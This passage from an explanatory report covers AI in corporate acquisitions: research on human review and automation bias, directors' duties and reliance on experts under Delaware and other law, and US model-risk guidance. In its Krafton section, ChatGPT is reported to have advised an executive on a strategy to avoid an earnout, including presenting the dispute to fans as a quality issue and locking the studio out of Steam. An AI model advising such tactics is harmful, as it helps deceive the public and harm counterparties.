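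More capable models may not behave more like the rational investor of finance textbooks. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) used AI models to repeat an experiment in which people decided how much to invest after seeing share price charts. Each model saw 1,000 charts four times. The larger models' investments depended more strongly on the preferences that the original study found in people but traditional finance theory leaves out. Together with the evidence on anchoring, this result makes it doubtful that AI would avoid the errors human buyers make.

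Research on predicting deal outcomes mostly concerns whether a deal will close. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) is about merger arbitrage, in which investors buy shares in a company after its takeover is announced and profit if the deal closes. Its models estimate the probabilities that the deal will close as announced, fail because someone makes a higher bid, or fail without one. They also predict the number of days to closing and explain the main risks.

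Such a forecast could help Alder estimate whether competition authorities will block its purchase of Brook, but not whether Brook is worth buying. Researchers can usually see within a year or so whether a deal closed, which gives them thousands of clear results for training and testing. They need much longer to find out whether a purchase was worth its price, and even then they have to estimate what would have happened without it.

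Handing the valuation to AI would not remove the influence of a chief executive who wants the deal. If the executive or their staff write the instructions and ask for new versions until they get one they like, the result can have the same bias but look more neutral.

### Does human review improve the result?

Most companies have AI do the analysis and a person check it, to try to combine the strengths of both. Fifty-eight percent of Datasite's respondents said they rely on human review to build trust in AI's output. This doesn't show whether the review improves the output, but researchers have tested that many times outside dealmaking.

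*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together did a task, such as diagnosing diseases or spotting fake reviews. The researchers compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

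| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, when that was the people | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two alone, choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, creating something | +0.19 |

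AI therefore helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The last figure could be due to chance. Results varied enormously between experiments, so these averages don't predict how a particular bank's review will work.

People made the AI's answers worse in one experiment and better in another, though both came from the same research team and used the same design and an equally accurate AI. When the task was to recognise fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

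A simple formula shows why review can do harm. Let e be the share of the AI's figures that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct figures that the reviewer spoils by changing them. After the review:

Share still wrong = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Suppose an analyst at Alder's bank corrects half of the errors and spoils 3% of the correct figures. If 10% of the agent's figures are wrong, the review reduces that to 7.7%. If a better agent gets only 2% wrong, the same review raises that to 3.9%. The analyst is as skilled as before but has fewer errors to correct and more correct figures to spoil. A reviewer whose changes helped last year may therefore need to make fewer this year, or ask a colleague before making them.

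The formula counts all errors equally, but some matter more than others in a valuation. If the reviewer introduces errors into a few small expense items but discovers that Brook's debt is missing, the review is well worth doing. Errors that would change the price deserve most of a reviewer's time.

For now, experienced bankers are probably in the same position as the people who identified birds. In the valuation test by Lu and colleagues, every senior analyst beat the best AI agent, but a few juniors did not, and juniors do the first check at most banks. The junior lawyers who discarded relevant litigation documents are another reason to be cautious about relying on juniors for that check.

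The meta-analysis may not apply well to deals, for several reasons. About 85% of its results come from tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, while building a valuation is closer to the creative tasks, where people and AI together seemed to do better. Most of the experiments also predate today's AI agents. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. They showed a small gain over the better of the two alone, but it could have been chance.

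Newer trials with doctors give broadly similar results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial, on managing patients' treatment, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

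### Evidence from financial analysts

Share analysts also read accounts and make forecasts under time pressure, so research on them comes closer to deal work. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system on company reports, industry trends and economic data, and it beat most human analysts. The analysts did better with complex companies that had many intangible assets, such as brands and patents, while the AI did better when there was a large amount of clear information. The version Cao and colleagues published in 2024 adds that analysts also did better with companies in financial distress, and that combining analysts with the AI greatly reduced extreme errors.

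Brook has elements of both cases. Its accounts and thousands of contracts suit the machine, while the family's relationships with customers are an intangible asset that may not survive the sale. However, the study combined analysts and AI statistically, by giving the analysts' forecasts to a model as an additional input. It does not show that an analyst who reads and corrects an AI forecast would do equally well. A bank could copy the method by having a person and an agent value Brook separately and comparing the results.

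How busy the reviewer is also seems to matter. In December 2023 FactSet, a supplier of financial data, added an AI tool called Mercury to its platform at no extra cost. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that used other data suppliers, before and after the tool was added. The data covered 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024.

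After the change, the FactSet reports used 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and applied 21% more methods of analysis. Analysts were also more likely to publish within three days of a company's results. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered more complex sets of companies, worked in smaller teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. The decline was weak or absent among analysts with less to process.

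Xue and colleagues think the analysts had more information than they could process. They trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same information, and its forecasts were no less accurate for the FactSet reports or for the busiest analysts. If the information had been poor, the model's forecasts should have been less accurate there too. The researchers also found little sign that analysts were rushing, since the loss of accuracy was not concentrated in the fastest reports.

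The study is observational, and the researchers could see whether a report cited FactSet but not whether its author had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the analysts who cited it later may also have differed from those who cited it earlier. The researchers adjusted for many such differences and found no similar change for three rival data suppliers, which makes the result fairly convincing. An analyst who uses AI while working on three deals at once may well produce a longer report on Brook but a worse forecast.

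Consulting AI may also make executives overconfident. In an experiment published in the Harvard Business Review in 2025, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and then everyone forecast again. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, but its forecasts were worse than the discussion group's.

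One company's share price over one month is weak evidence about accuracy, because the optimistic forecasts would have looked better if the price had jumped. The change in confidence is more interesting. Colleagues who discuss a forecast disagree with each other and may notice that nobody knows the answer, whereas a chatbot's long, fluent reply can make a guess seem well researched. If Alder's directors each consult an AI assistant before the meeting, they may arrive more certain and less willing to argue.

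### Automation bias

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes its two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst accepts an agent's forecast that counts cost savings as revenue. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not mention it, as when a lawyer never opens an unflagged contract with Brook's largest customer.

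Even a diligent reviewer can have this bias, because finding nothing wrong in the last 50 outputs gives them some reason to expect that the next one will be right. Effort also affects how much people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people could correct suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. An analyst will probably correct a growth rate in one cell more readily than rebuild a whole forecast.

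Specialists are also prone to automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples), found its clearest form, mistakes they would have been unlikely to make without the AI, in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, perhaps because there were too few to show a difference, but it did seem to make them more severe. This matters for banks working to a tight auction deadline.

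The same pathologists often made the opposite mistake: they were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even when the AI was right. In the formula, automation bias lowers c, the share of errors that a reviewer corrects, while too much distrust raises s, the share of correct figures that the reviewer spoils. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore lead them to correct more errors but also to spoil more correct figures.

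Some groups are less likely than others to follow wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task done with help from an AI system. On easy items where the AI was wrong, the West Point participants followed it significantly less often. Attitudes to AI and previous experience with it did not explain who followed the wrong advice. Military training may have helped, but the academy also selects its students, and the study can't separate the two effects, so a bank could not assume that a training course would have the same result.

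The AI's explanations help less than one might expect, and they can even make a wrong answer more persuasive. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and images meant to explain the recommendations did not remove the effect.

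*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may explain some of these disappointments. Explanations reduced excessive trust in the AI when checking its answer was easy compared with doing the whole task. In a valuation, this is a reason to provide links to source documents rather than written justifications. Checking a paragraph that defends a 3% growth rate takes an analyst almost as much work as choosing the rate from scratch.

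Another method is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Alder's banker might write down a range for Brook's value and the three assumptions that matter most, then open the agent's model. If the two differ, the banker has to find out why. *Trusting the Tool* reports that such measures reduce excessive trust, but they also take some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

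### Can a human check legitimise a bad system?

A rule that requires human review may do harm if reviewers often fail, because it makes everyone else feel safe. Green (2021) made this argument after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He found that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require, partly because of automation bias. He also found that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial systems without dealing with their underlying problems, because they create the expectation that a person will catch the mistakes.

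The promise also shifts blame to the reviewer. Suppose Alder's bank buys a valuation agent that often gets terminal values wrong, and its policy requires an analyst to approve every model. When a bad valuation reaches the board, the supplier can point to the policy, and the bank can blame the analyst, who had two hours to check 40 sheets, instead of the people who chose the tool and set the deadline. Green made a similar point in the Financial Times in 2025 about human overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). An opinion article in FedScoop, a publication on government technology, adds that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise or support to challenge the system.

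Green wants institutions to take over the main responsibility for checking algorithms, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

One reply to Green is that his first claim is too pessimistic for deals. The experiments show that people improve on AI when they are better at the task, and senior analysts still are. Reviewers can also do better when checking is easy or when they commit to a view beforehand. But these results support review by particular people under particular conditions, not a bank policy that only requires someone to approve the model. Green and his critics could largely agree on this point.

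A second reply is that Green writes about governments, whose algorithms can decide whether someone receives a benefit or goes to prison. Those people can't go elsewhere, whereas Alder chooses its bank and can refuse to rely on the agent. A private company also has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because Brook's 600 employees and Alder's small shareholders have no say in how the bank checks its valuation, and some of them will be harmed if the valuation is wrong.

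Another objection is that catching errors is not the only reason to require a human decision. Even a director who never catches a mistake in a spreadsheet chooses how much risk the company takes and can lose their job over that choice. Green's criticism does not undermine that role, but it makes the role harder to use as an excuse for weak checking. Directors who must answer for the purchase need to know whether reviewers could have found a serious error in the analysis. The bank could give them evidence by planting known errors in old models and counting how many its reviewers find.

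## What must directors do when AI informs their decision?

How much checking the law requires of directors depends on where their company is incorporated. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery specialises in business disputes. Suppose Alder is one of them.

Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company's business. In a cash purchase like this one, Alder's shareholders would normally have no vote, so the board's approval is the last decision on Alder's side. The directors' two main duties are loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own, and care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide.

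### The duty of care

The Delaware lawyer Thomas Uebler explains in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010) that directors must take the care that ordinarily careful people would take in similar circumstances. Before deciding, they must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available to them. Courts look mainly at how directors reached a decision, not at whether it was a good one, and directors breach their duty of care only through gross negligence. An Alder director who votes without opening the valuation might have breached this duty, but one who misreads a single line of it probably has not.

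If a shareholder sues, the judge starts from the business judgment rule, the presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. Unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption, the judge will not consider whether $200 million was a sensible price for Brook. If the shareholder rebuts it, the directors usually have to prove that both the price and the process by which they agreed to it were fair.

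Uebler quotes a 1996 ruling that explains this leniency. Directors usually own a tiny part of the company, so they gain little when a risky investment succeeds, but without protection each could owe the whole loss when it fails. Few people would approve an acquisition on those terms. A director who owns 0.1% of Alder would gain $12,000 if the purchase made its shareholders $12 million better off, but could owe the full $60 million if the purchase lost that much.

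AI may change what information counts as reasonably available to a board. When lawyers needed months to read 2,000 contracts, a board could settle for a sample. If a tool can search them all in a day, a shareholder could argue that information about a termination right in even the smallest contract was reasonably available. A court might reject that argument today because the tools still miss clauses, but the argument will get stronger as the tools improve.

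### Smith v. Van Gorkom and what followed

The best-known case of directors breaching the duty of care is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a railcar leasing company. He suggested a price of $55 a share to a buyer, then called a board meeting at a day's notice and spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no written valuation and had not read the merger agreement, but they approved the sale in about two hours.

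The price was 48% above the market price, and the directors had long business experience. The court still found them grossly negligent, partly because nobody had worked out what the company was worth. The finance chief had calculated only whether Trans Union would generate enough cash to pay off the loans for a buyout at $50 or $60 a share. An AI agent can make the same kind of mistake by correctly calculating something other than what the board needs to know. The directors argued that they had relied on Van Gorkom's report, but the court replied that he had not informed himself about the agreement either, and that directors are entitled to "good faith, not blind, reliance".

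Two of the five judges dissented. The majority said boards do not have to obtain an outside valuation or a fairness opinion. The case settled for about $23.5 million, more than twice what the directors' insurance covered. In 1986 Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law, which lets a company's charter remove directors' personal liability for damages for breaching the duty of care. The waiver does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or intentional misconduct. Most large listed companies have adopted one. If Alder has too, its directors will probably pay nothing for carelessly approving a faulty AI valuation, although a court could still block the deal before closing.

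Shareholders seeking damages must therefore show something worse than carelessness. *Lyondell v. Ryan* (2009) shows how hard that is. The directors of Lyondell, a chemical company, agreed to sell it for about $13 billion after less than a week of negotiation. The Delaware Supreme Court found no bad faith, because the directors had not knowingly and completely failed to do their job. By that standard, an Alder director who reads only an AI summary and asks two questions is far from acting in bad faith. Voting for the deal while knowing that the summary contains invented figures would be much closer to bad faith.

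Directors can also act in bad faith by not supervising the company at all. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, they are liable if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system or if they knowingly ignore warnings. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, expect judges to apply the same principles to AI, and note that a system is hard to monitor when nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. A shareholder would have a weak claim over one bad valuation, but a better one if Alder's staff had told the board three times that an agent was sending deal documents to outside servers and the board had done nothing.

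### Relying on other people

Delaware law does not require directors to rebuild every spreadsheet. Under section 141(e), they are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on any other person if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the person was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

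This is useful in acquisitions because valuation is uncertain. Uebler quotes a judge who wrote that a company's value is "not a point on a line, but a range of reasonable values". Directors who accept a careful bank's valuation of Brook at $189.5 million are not liable merely because another bank would have valued it at $225 million.

The protection may not extend to directors with a personal interest in the deal, such as an Alder director who owns a tenth of Brook and so gains if the bank's mistake leads Alder to overpay. Uebler reports that the Court of Chancery had confined section 141(e) to directors without such an interest. He objects that the statute contains no such limit, and that an honest director should not have to guarantee an expert's work. He concedes that the court was right to worry that a director could otherwise profit from an unfair deal and blame the adviser.

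### Can software be the expert?

No reported decision, in Delaware or elsewhere, seems to rule directly on whether directors may rely on AI output. Lawyers and students have written about the question, including Mojica in *AI In The C-Suite*, but for now the answer has to come from the statute's wording and older cases.

Most of the statute's wording suggests that software does not count as an expert. The statute refers to a "person", and an article on the legal news site Mondaq argues that AI is not one, because it cannot exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility. On this view, directors can rely only on the people who use and validate the AI. California's statute raises the same difficulty because, as the National Law Review points out, it covers officers, employees, board committees, and "counsel, independent accountants or other persons" with the relevant expertise.

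Alder's directors could try to get round this by saying they relied on the software's supplier, since a company is a legal person and boards routinely rely on banks and accounting firms. But a bank that values Brook gives its own opinion of Brook, whereas a software supplier usually knows nothing about it. Suppliers also commonly warn customers in their terms not to treat the output as professional advice.

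The directors could instead argue that an AI valuation saved in Alder's files is one of the company's records. This argument also seems weak. If saving a file were enough, a company could turn any unsupported claim into a record, and the rule about selecting experts with care would have little purpose.

The directors' safest argument is that they relied on the person who presented the valuation. If Alder's finance chief or its bank uses an agent, checks the result and presents it as their own work, the agent is a tool, much like Excel, and the directors have someone to question.

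Under this argument, directors could be protected even if the banker had forwarded the agent's model without reading it, because section 141(e) depends on what they reasonably believed. A director who never asks how the bank made the valuation may therefore keep protection that she would lose if she asked and learned that nobody had checked it. Courts can limit this advantage, because a director who deliberately avoids the answer is hardly relying in good faith. As more bankers use agents, it will also become less reasonable to assume, without asking, that a person did the work.

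One objection is that a rule protecting only reliance on people favours weak human experts over good software. If an agent one day values companies more accurately than any banker, boards may hire a banker just to sign the agent's work. The legislature could solve this by adding tested software to the list of protected sources, but it would then have to decide who sets the test and whether using the software still counts as reliance when nobody in the room can answer questions about the result.

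Directors may face substantial legal costs even if they have good defences. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* describes a hypothetical board that follows a strategy devised by an AI system nobody can explain, after which the share price collapses. The directors might win if sued, but they would depend on insurance and the company's promise to cover their costs.

### When a reliance defence fails

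In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed six grounds on which shareholders can challenge directors who relied on an expert. The right-hand column applies each ground to an Alder board paper based on AI output.

| Ground | Possible example at Alder |
|---|---|
| The directors did not in fact rely on the expert | They voted before the bank's valuation arrived |
| They did not rely in good faith | They knew that management had rerun the agent until it produced $220 million |
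| They did not reasonably believe that the subject was within the expert's competence | They knew that the "valuation team" was one marketing manager with a chatbot |
| Nobody selected the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were to blame | They approved a cheap AI valuation service without asking about its record |
| An important, available fact was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised | The paper does not consider what happens if the customer behind $30 million of Brook's sales leaves |
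| The decision amounted to waste or fraud | They paid $600 million for a business that nobody valued above $250 million |

The case concerned Disney's president, Michael Ovitz, who left after little more than a year with a payoff worth about $130 million. Disney's board had taken advice from a pay consultant, but the shareholders complained that nobody had added up the cost of dismissing Ovitz early. The consultant later wished he had made a spreadsheet. The court upheld the dismissal of most of the complaint but let the shareholders rewrite it. The directors won at trial, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2006. It said that under best practice, the committee members would have received a spreadsheet of the cost in each foreseeable situation.

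In 1995, when Disney hired Ovitz, that spreadsheet would have taken a few hours to make. An AI agent could now produce a first version in minutes, so a board would find it harder to explain why it never saw one. For Brook, the spreadsheet would show what Alder loses if the main customer leaves, if the savings arrive two years late, or if both happen.

Shareholders usually have to describe specific failings before they can demand internal emails or question witnesses, but if they have a proper reason, they can often get the board's minutes and papers first. Most of the grounds in the table become hard to argue if those documents record who checked the agent's work, what that person changed and which questions the directors asked. Minutes recording only that the board "received an AI-assisted valuation" do little to help the directors.

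### The United Kingdom, Germany and Australia

British directors must use reasonable care, skill and diligence under section 174 of the Companies Act 2006. A court measures a director against both what anyone in that role should know and what this director does know, so a former banker on Alder's board would have to examine the valuation more expertly than a former engineer. In a case about the collapse of Barings Bank, the High Court held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it and understand the business well enough to do so. Britain has no statutory business judgment rule, although judges are reluctant to second-guess honest commercial decisions. Unlike Delaware, Britain does not let a company excuse its directors in advance from liability for negligence.

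Since 2005, Germany's Stock Corporation Act has included a business judgment rule that protects executives who could reasonably assume they were acting on adequate information and for the company's benefit. The executives have to prove this themselves. In its 2011 *ISION* decision, the Federal Court of Justice held that executives who rely on legal advice must give all the facts to an independent, qualified adviser and then check for themselves whether the answer is plausible. A chatbot would be hard to treat as a qualified adviser because it holds no professional qualification. The plausibility check is more useful for valuations, because directors can do it even if they couldn't build the valuation model.

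Australian law, like section 141(e), lets directors rely in good faith on employees and professional advisers, but it also requires them to make an independent assessment of what they were told. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of Centro, a shopping centre owner, had approved accounts that listed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on the finance staff and the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. The Federal Court held that they had breached their duty, because they knew about the debts and would have noticed the mistake if they had read the accounts with enough care.

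Centro's directors also blamed the volume and complexity of their papers. The judge was unsympathetic, since a board controls what information it receives and can ask for less. That control matters more now that an AI agent can write 300 pages overnight. *Healey* was about annual accounts, which directors have a specific duty to approve, so it may apply less strictly to acquisition papers. But a director who had read only an AI summary of Centro's accounts could also have missed the debt, and the ruling gives little reason to think the summary would have excused the mistake.

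The penalties were mild. The court fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the finance chief from managing companies for two years, but it did not fine or ban the non-executive directors.

### Krafton: a chatbot and a $250 million earnout

Vice Chancellor Will's opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026) gives the most detailed judicial account of an executive using AI in a deal. The case was a contract dispute over what the buyer did after closing. The judge did not decide whether any director had breached a duty of care, and section 141(e) was not at issue.

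In October 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million upfront and promised an earnout of up to $250 million, based on the studio's revenue over its best four consecutive quarters. For every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, Krafton would owe $3.12, more than the sale itself brought in, until the earnout reached its maximum at about $150 million in revenue.

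The sellers knew that a buyer in that position might prefer a slow year. The contract therefore gave the two founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the chief executive, Ted Gill, control of the studio's operations, including launch dates, for as long as any of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for causes listed in the contract.

In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing an early version of *Subnautica 2* that August would produce an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover", and wrote that doing so would breach a director's fiduciary duty.

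Kim discussed the problem with Krafton's lawyers and with Maria Park, the company's head of corporate development. On 2 June Park warned him that dismissing the three men for cause would probably not cancel the earnout and might expose Krafton to a lawsuit and reputational damage. Kim then consulted ChatGPT and complained to Park that it too was now answering that the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

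He kept asking, and at ChatGPT's suggestion he formed a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. In case there was no deal, ChatGPT recommended presenting the dispute to fans as a matter of quality, locking the studio out of Steam (the online shop where it sold its games) and preparing legal material. The judge found that Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month. Krafton took control of the Steam page and falsely told fans that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game.

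Krafton dismissed all three men on 1 July. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. Fortis Advisors, which represented the studio's former shareholders, sued nine days later. During the lawsuit, Krafton stopped defending that reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly withdrawn from their jobs and that all three men had downloaded huge numbers of company files.

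Neither reason convinced the judge. The relevant cause for dismissal in the contract was an "intentional act of dishonesty", which she read as requiring an aim to deceive. Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles for months, and its own payroll records showed their salaries had fallen from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. The downloads were wrong, but the men made them to protect the studio's work during the takeover, kept the files confidential and returned them.

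On 16 March 2026 she ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill, restore his access to Steam and leave the launch decision to him. She did not reinstate the founders, because Gill's return was enough to restore the sellers' control. She extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence, to 15 September 2026, with an option for a further six months. She left damages for a second phase.

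That phase never produced a ruling. Parreno's *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated* (2026) reports that Gill and Krafton kept fighting over the launch. The game came out in May and sold more than four million copies. The Korea Times' *Krafton, Unknown Worlds settle legal dispute over bonuses* (2026) reports that the two sides settled and agreed to withdraw all pending lawsuits as of 30 June. There is no sign of an appeal. Holt's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026) reports that Gill left again as part of the outcome. According to Parreno, the developers will receive larger bonuses than the contract required.

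ChatGPT's first answer was reasonable and matched Park's. Kim ignored both warnings. If Alder agrees an earnout with Brook's family, Alder's board could require a lawyer's written advice before management changes anything that affects the payment.

### AI chats as evidence

Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, put the AI chats at the centre of the case. Their title probably overstates the chats' importance. Krafton lost because it could not prove a cause for dismissal that the contract recognised, and it would most likely have lost that argument even without the chats. The chats, together with internal messages and the earnout forecasts, revealed the motive. The judge did not believe Krafton's executives when they testified that they would have dismissed the three men over the downloads alone, because their messages from June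 were about the money.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. The court still saw the substance of that answer and of the later strategy, because he had told Park about the first in a message and sent the second to a colleague. In general, someone who destroys records when a lawsuit is foreseeable also risks a penalty, or a judge assuming that the records would have hurt their case.

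Conversations with a lawyer are usually privileged, so the other side cannot demand to see them. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's own chats with an AI tool may not be privileged if they do not involve legal advice from counsel, and that the other side may be able to obtain the prompts. The Krafton opinion did not rule on privilege, but because of this risk, an Alder director who wants to know whether the company can withdraw from the purchase should ask its lawyers before asking a chatbot.

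Prompts can be more revealing than emails, because people write them without imagining another reader. If Alder's finance chief types "find reasons to raise the growth rate until Brook is worth $220 million", a shareholder has good evidence that anyone who knew about the prompt did not rely on the valuation in good faith. Records can also protect a director. If she asks the AI how losing its largest customer would affect Brook, then emails the same question to the bank, the log and the email are evidence that she informed herself before she voted.

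## What rules bind the banks, advisers and valuers who use AI?

Alder's directors may rely on their bank's valuation, but the rules for the bank's work depend on what kind of firm it is. Morgan Stanley and Evercore both helped OpenAI develop its product for dealmakers. Morgan Stanley owns banks that take deposits, so the Federal Reserve supervises the whole group. Evercore is mainly an independent adviser, so guidance for banks has little relevance to its merger work. Both firms, like most large banking groups, give merger advice through broker-dealers, which are firms licensed to deal in shares and other securities. Bank guidance may therefore not apply to the people who value Brook, even if they work for a banking group.

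### US guidance on models

From 2011, American banks followed SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on model risk management, which is a firm's system for testing, approving and monitoring the quantitative models it relies on. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), tells banks to adapt their practices to their size and to the models they use. *MRM Guidance SR 26-2 In the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing from the consultancy CRA, describes the older letter as "comparatively prescriptive".

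The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with many complex models may need it too. It is not enforceable. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Regulators can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or endangers itself.

It is unclear whether a valuation of Brook counts as a model, so the bank has to decide. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, and it excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. A discounted cash flow valuation uses financial theory, but one with five yearly forecasts and a terminal value is hardly complex. A merger model with thousands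 of linked cells might qualify.

The bank may give little attention even to a model that qualifies. The agencies want the strictest checks on models that matter most to the bank's own decisions, but the decision to buy Brook is Alder's. If the valuation is $20 million too high, Alder loses the money and the bank may still collect its fee. A lawsuit or a lost client would hurt the bank, but it could still reasonably give a model of its own mortgage losses much higher priority than the valuation model.

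### Validation and independent challenge

Validation means assessing whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. SR 26-2 divides it into three parts.

A validator first assesses the design, which the agencies call conceptual soundness. For Brook, the validator would ask where the 9% discount rate came from, what evidence supports the later growth rate and what the bank left out.

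Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. This works well for loan defaults but poorly for acquisitions, whose results take years to appear. The bank could instead have its agent rebuild the models for 20 closed deals. If the agent deducted the target's debt correctly in all 20, it could still deduct it incorrectly in up to 14% of deals, by the same calculation that Alder's lawyers used for unflagged contracts.

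Monitoring continues after the bank has approved the model. If the supplier releases a new version of the AI model behind the agent, the bank would need to run the 20 deals again.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. The agencies allow a bank to use a model before validation if the business need is urgent, provided that the bank considers the model's limits, explains them to the relevant people and adds suitable controls. Nearly all work in an auction is urgent, so a bank that wants to keep this exception rare should decide beforehand who can grant it.

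The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", which is critical analysis of a model by experts who have relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A junior analyst on Alder's deal team may know how to value a pump maker, but she works for the banker who wants the deal to close. She may find it hard to tell him that his growth rate is too high.

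SR 26-2 emphasises the rigour of a review more than the reviewers' place in the organisation. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes this as a more flexible approach to organisational independence. A small bank could ask a banker from another deal team to review Brook's valuation instead of setting up a separate department. This flexibility also makes it easier to call a quick check by a friendly colleague an independent review.

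### What applies to generative AI

The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of SR 26-2 because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". Conventional machine learning remains in scope. The guidance can therefore cover a statistical model that ranks possible targets but not an agent that builds the whole valuation. The agent's finished workbook may still be covered if it is complex enough to count as a model, because the definition does not depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the formulas. A bank that read the guidance this way would validate the workbook under SR 26-2 and choose its own controls for the agent.

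Banks are still expected to have controls for agents despite the exclusion. Under a footnote in SR 26-2, they should use their existing risk management and governance to determine the controls for tools that the guidance does not cover. Separate guidance from 2023 describes how banks should investigate and monitor outside suppliers, including suppliers of AI. The agencies proposed a looser replacement on 11 September 2026, but the 2023 version remains in place for now, as Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains. The agencies extended the comment period in November. The replacement would not be enforceable either, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026).

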